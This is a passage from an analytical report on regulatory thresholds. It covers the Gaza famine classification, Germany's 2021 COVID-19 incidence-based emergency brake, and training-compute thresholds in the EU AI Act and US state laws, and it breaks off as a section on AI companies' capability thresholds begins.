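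The December reply did not address Israel's strongest objection, which was about deaths. Israel expected 100–200 deaths a day in a famine, and the recorded number was six a day. The true number would have had to be about 17 times that to reach even the lower end of the range. The health ministry was almost certainly missing deaths, but the committee did not estimate how many.

### What later data showed

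More food entered Gaza after a ceasefire began in October 2025, and in December the IPC reported that no part of Gaza was still in famine. TRT World's *Gaza famine risk eases briefly, nearly 2M still face hunger crisis* reports that over 100,000 people had still been in Phase 5 between mid-October and the end of November. By July 2026 all five governorates were in Phase 3, and the rate of acute malnutrition had fallen to a level the IPC classes as acceptable. *Two-thirds of Gaza may face acute hunger by year-end despite improvements* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that about 59 per cent of the population still faced crisis levels of hunger or worse. COGAT also dismissed that analysis as biased, and Israel's foreign ministry said that Israel does not restrict the entry of food.

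These figures show that hunger eased, but they do not measure the death rate in Gaza City in July and August 2025. They are more useful for judging the committee's forecast that famine would reach two more governorates, Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis, by the end of September. The famine did not spread as forecast. The committee argued that such a forecast should count as effective, not inaccurate, if it prompts action that prevents the famine. More supplies began to enter in early August, but by this standard a forecast could hardly ever be judged wrong in a place where aid increased.

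The committee also described a cycle in Gaza since the war began. Restrictions on supplies raised malnutrition, an IPC alert followed, more supplies entered and malnutrition fell a little. A few months later the restrictions returned. A single famine threshold makes this cycle easier, whether or not anyone intends it, because pressure to let in food falls as soon as conditions are slightly better than famine. A separate, lower level for ending the emergency response would help keep up the pressure.

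### The case against a fixed death rate

In a 2026 *Lancet* paper, *Rethinking current famine classification*, de Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey questioned whether famine classification should depend on deaths at all. They incorrectly describe the Gaza declaration as "retracted" in December 2025. The committee reaffirmed that month that famine had existed in the summer, and the IPC changed only the classification for the later period.

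The first objection is that experts designed the death threshold for rural Africa. Before the war, Gaza had less than 0.1 deaths per 10,000 people a day, so its death rate would have to rise more than twentyfold to reach the threshold. In rural Somalia or South Sudan, a sixfold or sevenfold rise would be enough.

A region with a lower normal death rate can take longer to reach the threshold. In the earlier example, a region that normally had 30 deaths a day reached it in 2.7 months. A region of the same size with 10 deaths a day would take 4.3 months at the same rate of doubling, and some 6,900 more people than usual would have died by then. The number of extra deaths per day at the threshold differs much less, at 170 in the first region and 190 in the second. A fixed rate is therefore defensible if "famine" is supposed to mean a certain number of additional deaths, but it works badly for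 detecting starvation in a population that was healthy beforehand.

During the Dutch "Hunger Winter" of 1944–45, rations in the occupied west fell below 1,500 kilocalories a day three months before deaths increased. Infant deaths in the major cities rose to four times their pre-war level, and deaths among children aged one to four rose sevenfold. Yet about 3.4 per 10,000 infants and 0.5 per 10,000 of the older children died each day, both below the IPC's separate threshold of four per 10,000 for children under five. In several other famines, deaths rose most in proportional terms among children aged five to 14, on whom the IPC focuses less.

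De Zwarte and her co-authors suggest collecting more sensitive measures, above all birthweight. Babies whose mothers went hungry in the last three months of pregnancy during the Dutch famine weighed 300 grams less than those born before it. A fall in birthweights can reveal hunger before deaths rise. But newborns have to be weighed, which is difficult when health services collapse. In August 2025, only half of Gaza's hospitals were even partly working. The number of births also falls during a famine, but too late to serve as a warning.

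Their last objection is that when the label depends on data about deaths, a government or army that wants to avoid it has a reason to keep surveyors out. War can also keep them out without anyone intending it. UN News' *Drought and War Push Darfur and Kordofan Towards Famine* describes an October 2026 IPC alert about Sudan. The alert cited a survey that had found malnutrition rates of 38 and 30.8 per cent in two camps for displaced people, both above the famine threshold. Hunger was severe and death rates were high, but the Famine Review Committee did not have enough survey data for a full analysis.

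### Credibility and the earlier phases

Defenders of the strict tests worry about the opposite error. Russo told Edwards that the worst outcome would be declaring a famine where there was none, because people would not listen the next time. This is the same trade-off as in Roulston and Smith's model, in which a higher threshold is better if false alarms make people less likely to heed warnings. The size of this effect is hard to judge for famines because there have been so few declarations. NPR's *A declaration of famine is rare* (2025) lists Somalia in 2011 and South Sudan in 2017 and 2020 as earlier cases, and the only declarations since have been in Sudan and Gaza.

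Arif Husain, chief economist of the UN's World Food Programme, argued for a method that takes hours instead of weeks, since aid workers in a war zone may have only a few hours to collect data. Emily Farr of the charity Oxfam thought the classification did not come too late, but that donors should act earlier. The two proposals address different delays. A faster method would shorten the time between crossing the thresholds and confirming a famine, but the thresholds would still not be crossed until enough people had died.

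The IPC has two earlier triggers, Phase 3 (crisis) and Phase 4 (emergency). Households in Phase 3 skip meals or sell things they need to earn a living, and those in Phase 4 may already face very high malnutrition and more deaths than usual. Households in both phases need urgent help, but Roy told Edwards that countries can stay in these phases for months or years without getting enough help.

One reason is a shortage of money. By the end of October 2025, donors had provided $10.5 billion of the $29 billion needed for the people most at risk, according to allAfrica's *New FAO-WFP Report Warns of Shrinking Window*. The National's *UN warns of worsening hunger in Middle East* (2026) reports that funding for food and nutrition aid in the five places of greatest concern fell by 62 per cent between 2022 and 2025.

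The earlier phases also cover too many people for donors to use them to decide where to act first. Between February and May 2026, nearly 19.5 million people in Sudan, 41 per cent of the population, were in Phase 3 or worse. When a trigger has already been met across so much of a country, and remains met from year to year, it no longer gives donors a particular day on which to act. A famine declaration does, but it comes only after people have begun to die in large numbers.

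## Germany's 2021 incidence limit for COVID-19 restrictions

Infection counts give an earlier warning than the deaths that famine analysts have to wait for, because most patients test positive before they go to hospital. In April 2021 Germany's parliament passed a law, known as the federal emergency brake (*Bundesnotbremse*), that automatically imposed restrictions on daily life wherever infections stayed above a fixed level.

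The law used the seven-day incidence, the number of new infections recorded per 100,000 inhabitants over seven days. A district of 200,000 people reached an incidence of 100 when it recorded 200 infections in a week. The Robert Koch Institute (RKI), Germany's public health agency, published the figure every day.

Federal and state leaders had already agreed on an emergency brake at the same threshold, but left the states to apply it. The Local, an English-language news site, reports that Hamburg reversed its reopening in mid-March after three days above 100, while other states largely avoided doing so. Parliament then made the brake mandatory.

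### How the brake switched on and off

Brandner, Jacobi and colleagues (2021), in *Antrag auf abstrakte Normenkontrolle beim Bundesverfassungsgericht*, a motion against the law from the far-right party AfD, quote the whole provision. Its main levels were:

| Seven-day incidence in a city or district | Consequence from the day after next |
|---|---|
| Above 100 on three consecutive days | Households may meet only one other person; curfew from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.; restaurants, leisure and cultural venues and most shops close; pupils alternate between classroom and home |
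| Above 150 on three consecutive days | Closed shops may no longer admit customers who have an appointment and a negative test |
| Above 165 on three consecutive days | Classroom teaching stops, with possible exceptions for final-year classes and special schools |
| Below 100, 150 or 165 on five consecutive working days | The general restrictions, the ban on appointments or the ban on classroom teaching ends |

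Restrictions switched on and off at the same incidence, so only the longer run of days required to lift them guarded against rapid switching. The run was counted in working days, which include Saturdays in German law, and a Sunday or holiday did not interrupt it. A district whose incidence fell from 101 to 99 and stayed there could therefore lift the restrictions after about a week. The law took effect on 24 April, according to the Bundesgesundheitsministerium's *FAQ on the new Protection against Infections Act* (2021), and expired on 30 June. By 24 April the national incidence was already above 160.

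### From the first high reading to fewer hospital admissions

CODAG, a group of statisticians at the University of Munich, reported that at the start of Germany's second wave the number of intensive-care patients was growing by about 7 per cent a day, or doubling roughly every ten days. If infections in a district grow at that rate and its incidence passes 100 on day 1, the third reading above 100 comes on day 3 and the restrictions start on day 5.

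The published figure describes the past, because people take about a week to develop symptoms, get a test and enter the records, and the count then looks back over seven days. Suppose the average infection in it is ten days old, and that a change in infections takes 14 days to show in hospital admissions. Even if the restrictions stop all growth at once, both figures keep rising:

| Day | Event | Published incidence | Hospital admissions (day 1 = 100) |
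|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First reading above 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | Restrictions begin | 131 | 131 |
| 15 | Incidence stops rising | 258 | 258 |
| 19 | Admissions stop rising | 258 | 338 |

Daily hospital admissions would thus more than triple before the restrictions began to reduce them. If infections doubled every 20 days instead, admissions would rise by 87 per cent. The statutory wait accounts for only four of the 18 days. Restricting contacts on the day of the first high reading would have lowered the peak by about a quarter, but a single batch of late test results could then have closed a town's restaurants.

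### The court's reasons and the critics

In November 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court, in *Federal pandemic emergency brake I* (2021), rejected complaints against the curfew and the limits on meeting people. It accepted parliament's reasons for using the incidence, which were that it gave the earliest warning of rising infections and an early indication of how many patients and deaths would follow, and that the public could look it up and understand it easily. The court also held that parliament had acted within its margin of judgement in choosing 100 as the limit. In a decision that June, it had already accepted the assumption that contact tracing could no longer contain the virus above that level (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2021).

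The complainants also objected that the law's restrictions applied without any decision by an official. Parliament normally leaves officials to apply its general rules, and people can challenge those officials' decisions in court. The judges replied that an epidemic calls for general measures anyway. Without the statute, state governments would have issued regulations, which take hardly more account of individual circumstances. People could still ask an ordinary court to declare that a restriction did not apply to them. Parliament also had evidence that leaving the matter to the states had produced gaps in protection.

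Linking restrictions to smaller areas would have burdened fewer people, but the court thought it would also have been less effective. In a separate ruling on schools, the court counted it in the law's favour that schools closed fully only at an incidence of 165, according to a press release reposted by LabourNet (2021).

The court asked only whether parliament's assumptions were tenable on the evidence of April 2021, when 6.9 per cent of the population had received two vaccine doses. The same reasoning would probably have upheld a limit of 80 or 120, so the ruling is weak evidence that 100 was the right number. The court added that the longer such a rule stays in force, the less parliament may rely on its first uncertain forecast if it could have obtained better data. This rule expired after ten weeks, before that condition mattered.

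Brandner and colleagues argued that the incidence showed too little about local conditions to justify automatic restrictions in any particular case. The legal scholar Kingreen made a narrower objection in evidence to parliament. An older provision already required state governments to take "comprehensive" measures above 50, and the new one added a second set of rules above 100. Because the incidence was volatile and states could still impose stricter measures, he argued, people would struggle to know which rules applied and the restrictions would not be uniform. This is a serious defect in a bright-line rule, though the law partly addressed it by requiring local authorities to announce when restrictions would start and end.

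A company that ran a Berlin restaurant complained that parliament had chosen the limit of 100 arbitrarily (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2022). The same complaint could be made about any exact threshold for a risk that grows continuously. A stronger objection is that the meaning of an incidence of 100 changed over the year as testing and vaccination expanded.

### Did the brake reduce infections?

New infections in Germany fell by almost 80 per cent during May 2021. The best evidence that the brake contributed comes from Schuppert, Polotzek and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´*. They calculated the average daily change in infections for each state and age group in three periods: the growth phase in late March, the slowdown from 29 March to 24 April, and the three weeks after the brake began.

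Growth in infections began to slow about three weeks before the brake, but the decline afterwards was much steeper. Before 24 April, infections grew more slowly in states with strict limits on contacts than in states with looser ones, and this difference disappeared once the whole country had similar rules. Hamburg, which already had a curfew, was the only state where the brake brought no significant further change. One would expect these patterns if the restrictions worked.

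However, the analysis compares the periods before and after the brake, and other things changed in the same weeks. It also treats the brake as starting everywhere on 24 April, although the law applied district by district. Comparing districts just above an incidence of 100 with those just below it would be a better test, provided they were otherwise similar.

Other data suggest that the epidemic was already levelling off. CODAG found that new intensive-care admissions had been falling since 9 or 10 April in Bavaria, Thuringia, Rhineland-Palatinate and the Berlin-Brandenburg area, two weeks before the law took effect. Vaccination of the oldest people could explain part of that fall even if infections were still rising. But Dings, Götz and colleagues estimated that on 21 April each infected person was passing the virus to 0.975 others on average, so infections had roughly stopped growing (*Mathematische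 Modellierung des Verlaufs der SARS-CoV-2-Pandemie in den deutschen Bundesländern und Landkreisen*, 2021).

Gabler, Raabe and colleagues (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Strategies to Contain Sars-Cov-2*, tried to separate the other causes. They built a computer model of individual people who meet at home, work, school and elsewhere, fitted it to German data, and ran it with and without rapid tests, vaccination and the change of season. The effect of each factor depends on which others are present, so they averaged it over every order in which the three could be added. Rapid tests accounted for the largest share of the infections that the three factors together prevented, and vaccination for only 16 per cent.

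The model cannot show how much the brake achieved, because restrictions were the same in every run. Gabler and colleagues illustrated the strictness of the rules with an index that stayed the same when the details changed after early March. If the brake reduced contacts by more than the model allowed for, the estimated effect of tests or season may include some of the brake's effect.

The studies also disagree about the other causes. *Back to the Roots*, which used data up to 9 April, predicted that vaccination would stop infections growing around the end of April even if people's contacts did not change. Gabler and colleagues gave vaccination a smaller role. Schuppert and colleagues thought the season mattered little, because May was unusually cold. The *MODUS COVID Bericht* (2021), from modellers in Berlin, concluded in June that vaccination and the move outdoors were both slowing infections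 significantly. Berliners were then spending as much time away from home as in the month before the pandemic.

Even the *StopptCOVID Studie*, a large later study of German restrictions, could assess some measures only in combination because states had introduced them together. The brake probably sped up the decline, since people with fewer contacts infect fewer others, but none of these studies isolates by how much.

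### How testing and vaccination changed the count

If 300 people per 100,000 catch the virus in a week and tests find 30 per cent of them, the incidence is 90 and restaurants can open. If more testing finds 40 per cent, the incidence is 120 and restaurants have to close, although the same number of people caught the virus.

Germany expanded testing quickly in spring 2021. In March and April, the city of Tübingen relaxed its restrictions and offered mass rapid testing. Diederichs, Glawion and colleagues (2022), in *Is large-scale rapid CoV-2 testing a substitute for lockdowns?*, compared the surrounding county with a weighted combination of other areas. They found that Tübingen's reported cases rose by more than the comparison predicted, and attributed part of the increase to the extra tests.

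The emergency brake also affected the incidence figure that triggered it, because it allowed pupils into classrooms only if they took two tests a week. Rapid tests reduce infections when people who test positive stay at home, but they first raise the recorded number. A district that wanted to stay below 100 therefore had a reason to test less, even though more testing would have slowed the virus.

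Vaccination reduced the share of infections that led to severe illness. Suppose five of every 100 people with a recorded infection need hospital treatment at first, but only two do once most old people are vaccinated. An incidence of 250 then puts the same pressure on hospitals as 100 did before. But an unchanged limit now protects unvaccinated people less. If half the population is immune, an overall incidence of 100 means an incidence of 200 among the rest. No single limit could keep both the pressure on hospitals and the danger to unvaccinated people constant.

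### The change to hospital admissions

In September 2021 parliament made hospital admissions the main measure for new restrictions, counted as the number of COVID-19 patients admitted per 100,000 inhabitants over seven days. In November federal and state leaders agreed to tighten the rules in steps when this rate passed 3, 6 and 9. The rate depends much less on how many healthy people get tested, and it is closer to the harm the restrictions were meant to prevent.

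It also comes later. At the growth rate in the earlier example, a trigger that comes 14 days later has to be set 2.6 times lower to give the same protection.

Reporting delays also made the newest figure almost always too low, and the error was largest when admissions were rising fast. The RKI assigned each patient to the day a health office recorded the infection, not the day of admission. Someone whose infection was recorded on 1 November and who went into hospital on 9 November was missing from the figure published on 9 November, because it covered only infections recorded in the previous seven days. The RKI added the patient later, when it revised the figures for early November. It also published estimates that corrected for late reports.

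In November 2021, the state government of Baden-Württemberg expected COVID-19 patients to need up to 800 intensive-care beds within weeks. Its official justification for new restrictions, *Begründung zur dritten ÄnderungsVO zur 11. CoronaVO* (Landesregierung Baden-Württemberg, 2021), noted that new measures would take about 14 days to have an effect. The state kept its hospital-based alert stages but brought back the infection count as a trigger for restrictions in local hotspots. At the highest stage, districts with an incidence of at least 500 had to bar people from non-essential shops unless they were vaccinated or had recovered from COVID-19.

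### Imperial College's intensive-care triggers

In March 2020, Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London modelled a trigger based on severe illness, in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. In their model of Great Britain, people with symptoms and their households stayed at home throughout. Schools closed and everyone reduced their contacts only when the number of new COVID-19 patients in intensive care in a week passed a set level.

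In the main illustration, these extra measures started at 100 patients a week and stopped at 50, whereas the German rule used the same level for starting and stopping. Infections grew again after each stop, and the measures were in force about two-thirds of the time.

In other model runs, measures started at levels from 60 to 400 patients a week and stopped at a quarter of the starting level. If each infected person would otherwise infect 2.4 others, raising the starting level from 60 to 400 increased projected deaths over two years from under 10,000 to nearly 40,000. With no measures, the model projected 510,000 deaths.

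The levels had to be low because patients reach intensive care long after infection. If infections double every five days and take three weeks to lead to intensive care, weekly admissions would still rise from 100 to about 1,800 after measures had stopped all growth in infections.

Germany's brake came much later by this standard. Adjusted for population, Imperial's starting level of 100 new intensive-care patients a week would be about 130 in Germany. On 22 April 2021, two days before the restrictions began, Germany had 581 new intensive-care patients in a single day, according to the Federal Constitutional Court. That rate is about 30 times as high, though the count may include some transfers between hospitals. Imperial's rule was meant to keep infections low until a vaccine arrived, while Germany was already vaccinating and mainly wanted to prevent its hospitals from being overwhelmed.

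## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

The best-known threshold in AI law is in the European Union's AI Act, which places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Many more models have passed this threshold since it was set in 2023, and developers have found ways to make models more capable that add little to the FLOP count. This problem has lasted longer than a similar one with Germany's COVID-19 indicator, which parliament replaced within five months, after testing and vaccination had changed what an incidence of 100 meant.

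### What the count includes

Training compute is the total number of these operations, not the speed at which the chips perform them. For a language model, engineers estimate it from the number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts, and the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to predict the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP), just above the EU's cutoff.

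The hardware gives a second estimate. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but averages 40 per cent of that in practice. Together they perform about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them costs about $14 million.

Under the preamble to the AI Act, training compute includes all the computing a developer uses before release to make the model more capable. This includes computing used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data, which are training examples written by an AI model. Computing that users consume after release does not count.

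### Why lawmakers chose compute

Developers have to reserve chips before they can train a model, so they know roughly how much compute it will use months before anyone can test what it can do. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a critical paper by the AI developer Cohere, acknowledges two other advantages of compute, that outsiders can check it and that it applies to every kind of model.

Training compute is also harder to misstate than the headcount of a French firm. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. Because compute costs so much, a threshold also places the burden of testing mainly on companies that can afford it.

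Lawmakers based the two main thresholds on the size of existing models, not on a level of compute at which models become dangerous. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ was meant to cover the leading models of the day. The European Commission, quoted by Cohere, explained that nobody yet understood the capabilities of the most advanced models well enough, and that training them took roughly that much compute. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10²⁶, more than any model then known had used, in order to cover the next generation.

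### What each rule requires

| Rule | Compute cutoff | Other cutoff | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None, but the Commission can designate models below it | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Notify the Commission; test the model; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft |
| US executive order | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked in January 2025 | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government |
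| California's frontier AI law | 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning | Annual revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | In force since January 2026 | All: publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents. Above the revenue cutoff: also publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents |

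The state laws add a revenue threshold to spare small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. At the prices in the earlier example, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. An investor-funded start-up could pay that while its revenue was still below the threshold, and in California it would then not have to publish a safety framework. California also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large firm can't avoid this duty by training its models in a small subsidiary.

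The EU's threshold, by contrast, creates only a presumption. The Act defines a model with systemic risk mainly by its "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to have them. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model's particular characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument.

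*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes that developers should notify the Commission when they commit resources to the main training run. This would give the Commission the whole training period to prepare. The study also calls for clearer guidance on how certain a developer must be that the model will pass the threshold.

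The second route covers models below the cutoff, which the Commission can designate on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It weighs several criteria, including the number of users, and according to its guidance on AI agents, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive (European Commission). One study it commissioned, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, since some harms, such as those from biased answers, grow with use. Designation could correct many of the errors of a compute cutoff, but only if officials notice the models that warrant it.

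The Commission's guidelines also set a much lower threshold, treating a model as general-purpose only if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, images or video, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A specialised model for weather forecasting or transcription is exempt even above that level. Developers of general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of their training data.

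Most developers of the largest models can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code requires a developer to describe levels of risk and the safeguards it will need at each one. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. This forecast addresses the response-time problem by giving the developer a reason to start work on safeguards before it needs them.

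Crossing the EU threshold has had real consequences only since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. On 29 August it sent its first binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one group of requests covered safety, security and independent testing, and that recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models.

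### From one model to dozens

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. About two more appeared each month during 2024, and by June 2025 Epoch had identified more than 30. These counts rely on estimates of training compute because most developers no longer publish the figures.

Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to pass the cutoff in the following months. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass it within a few years. When they wrote the chapter, they had assumed it would apply to only five to 15 companies.

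The problem comes from combining a relative definition with an absolute number. The Act targets capabilities that match those of the best models, which improve every year, but the 10²⁵ threshold stays fixed. A model just above the threshold was among the world's most advanced in 2023 but may be far behind in 2026. Its developer still has to comply or argue for an exception.

A false alarm of this kind costs less than evacuating a town. A company that has spent $14 million on chips can usually afford some tests. But under the EU's presumption, the developer must also assess and reduce risks, protect the model and report incidents. And if officials have to review hundreds of models, they will have less time for the few that could do the most harm.

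### More capability at the same count

A more serious problem is that a model can stay below a threshold and still be among the most capable. Epoch concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a weaker model released six months earlier. GPT-4.5 had a very large first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For GPT-5, OpenAI appears to have used a smaller model and put more effort into the later stage, in which a model is trained to solve problems, because extra compute brought larger gains there at the time.

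Epoch expected the drop to be temporary, since developers would soon scale up the later stage too and run out of easy gains there. Still, a threshold set between the two models' training compute would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one. The Transformer article had suggested in 2024 that governments could set a threshold between GPT-4's compute and the amount expected for GPT-5. If they had set it close to the expected amount, they might have missed GPT-5.

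Developers can also give a finished model more computing power each time someone uses it. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning, or tries many solutions and keeps the best, often solves problems that it would fail at the first attempt. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute:

effective powers of ten = powers of ten in training + 0.7 × powers of ten added at the time of use

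In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP gets 10,000 times its normal compute on a task. That is equivalent to adding 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 powers of ten to its training compute, so it performs almost like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Its actual training compute is still 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's cutoff.

The rule is rough. Extra compute helps most with tasks whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics and programming, and Ord notes that many techniques stop helping after a certain point. If each task takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can also run only a hundredth as many tasks at once. A threshold that misses a model needing this much compute per task therefore matters less for harms that require millions of uses, such as mass fraud, than for harms that require solving one difficult problem once.

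Adding use-time compute to the threshold would be difficult. Ord argues that a training threshold identifies a dangerous object, whereas a combined one would depend on what each user does with the model. The developer may not know how much compute users apply if other companies run the model on their own machines. He suggests a lower cutoff, perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose training prepares them to benefit from extra compute during use. But someone would then have to judge which models those are, so the rule would no longer be a bright line.

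Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that the EU's threshold, the former US order and the emerging British rules all leave out computing at the time of use. This is true of the thresholds, but a developer that comes under the EU rules and signs the code must, when assessing a model's risks, consider how much computing power users will have. It may also use that amount to decide when to run extra tests. The gap therefore mainly affects models that never crossed the cutoff.

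A model can also gain ability by learning from the outputs of a larger or slower one. Ord uses the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go. Its model first proposed moves without looking ahead. A search program then ran the model thousands of times to look several moves ahead, which produced better moves but took much more computation. DeepMind trained the model to predict those better moves directly, so that its first guesses became almost as good as the search's. It repeated this process many times.

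Language models can learn from a larger model's answers. Under the EU Act, the compute used to generate those answers should count towards the new model's total, but it is usually far less than the compute used to train the larger model. Unless that training compute counts as well, the new model can gain much of the larger model's ability while its recorded compute is only a small fraction of the larger model's. New York's legislature tried to address this in the bill it passed in June 2025, which also covered models that learned from a frontier model if the compute for that step cost more than $5 million.

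### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* in 2024 while leading Cohere's research lab. According to Cohere's summary, she argues that training compute is a poor guide to capability, and that capability is a poor guide to risk. Better data, better training methods and new designs can improve a model without more compute. Risk also depends on where people use the model and what its developer has done to make it safe.

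One of Cohere's examples shows that one machine can replace many, but not that a task needed fewer operations. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in pictures, and a year later other researchers did the same with two cores and four graphics chips. Graphics chips perform far more operations a second than ordinary cores, so the smaller system could have performed as many operations as Google's.

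Language models provide better evidence. Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has eight billion parameters, outperforms the older Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many. The difference in compute is smaller, because Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, Llama took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fifth of Falcon's 4 × 10²⁴. The comparison shows how quickly the compute needed for a given ability can fall. It does not show that the EU's cutoff has missed a dangerous model, because both models are below it.

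Cohere also claimed that no existing model was likely to reach the thresholds. This was plausible for 10²⁶ in July 2024 but wrong for the EU's 10²⁵, which GPT-4 had already passed by Epoch's estimate. Cohere has an interest in the debate because strict thresholds could one day cover its own models, but that doesn't affect the comparison between Llama and Falcon.

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is an imperfect proxy. Like Koessler and colleagues, they argue that it should serve only as a first filter, and that restrictions should depend on test results. Without such a filter, governments would have to require expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that could not plausibly be dangerous, and small companies would suffer most. Transformer adds that the proposed alternatives are worse. The number of users, for example, becomes known only after release,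 when it may be too late to prevent harm.

This reply fits the former US order better than the EU Act. The order mainly required companies to report what they were doing, while under the Act, crossing the cutoff brings the full set of duties unless the developer wins an exception. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend making EU testing work more like a filter, by requiring the most rigorous and expensive safety tests only for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses.

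The two sides are also partly discussing different dangers. The Transformer article defends thresholds as a way to catch a dangerous ability when it first appears, and until 2024 the most capable models had consistently been those with the most training compute. Hooker's examples mostly concern smaller models that later catch up with older large ones, which the Transformer article expressly does not address. GPT-5 is a harder case for defenders of thresholds than Llama-3 8B, because it was a leading model that used less training compute than its predecessor.

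Another option is to define the leading models by what they can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts a model as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. That definition keeps pace with progress and would have included GPT-5. But nobody can apply it until a model has been trained and tested, so it doesn't give the early warning that made compute thresholds attractive. It also stops covering older models as the best ones improve, even though a model that could help someone build a weapon is no less dangerous than before.

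### The Commission and the 10²⁵ cutoff

The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. This power was meant to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art as methods and hardware improve.

From September 2024 to June 2025, the Commission's research centre worked with outside experts on how to classify models (European Commission (2025)). In their contribution, published in October 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended regular reviews of the threshold and continuous assessment by regulators and expert groups.

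In July 2025, the chairs of the code's safety chapter said the Commission could update the number, create a quick and reliable way for developers to contest the presumption, explore thresholds based on capabilities, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models. They also wanted the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, to enlarge its AI safety unit to 100 people. They had found that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier and working out what they meant for regulation. This is a serious weakness because the system relies on officials to designate dangerous models below the cutoff.

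*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold for another reason, to reduce the burden on their own companies. Mistral, a French company, makes models that the Act covers. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025, and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

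Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had asked it to. Parliament and the member states amended the AI Act that summer, mainly to give companies more time to comply with the rules for high-risk AI systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendments did not suspend or postpone the existing duties for general-purpose models. In September 2026, Ansari still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act to change it.

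One argument for waiting is that companies plan training runs long in advance, and a threshold that changes often is harder to plan for. But the delay leaves companies unsure whether the Commission will enforce the duties against every model above 10²⁵ FLOP.

Raising the EU cutoff to 10²⁶ FLOP would free many ordinary models from duties they may not need, but it would also let more models with dangerous abilities go unexamined. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 would then take less than 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, well below even the present cutoff. The cutoff would have to fall each year to catch every model with that ability, but it would have to rise to catch only the world's leading models. The EU could use two thresholds, a low one that requires a quick test for dangerous abilities and a higher one that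 brings the full duties.

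## Biological and cyber capability thresholds at AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set capability thresholds for their own models in safety frameworks, documents that describe dangerous abilities and the safeguards required once a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By early 2026 twelve companies had one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the AI policy institute GovAI.

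### How a test result leads to safeguards

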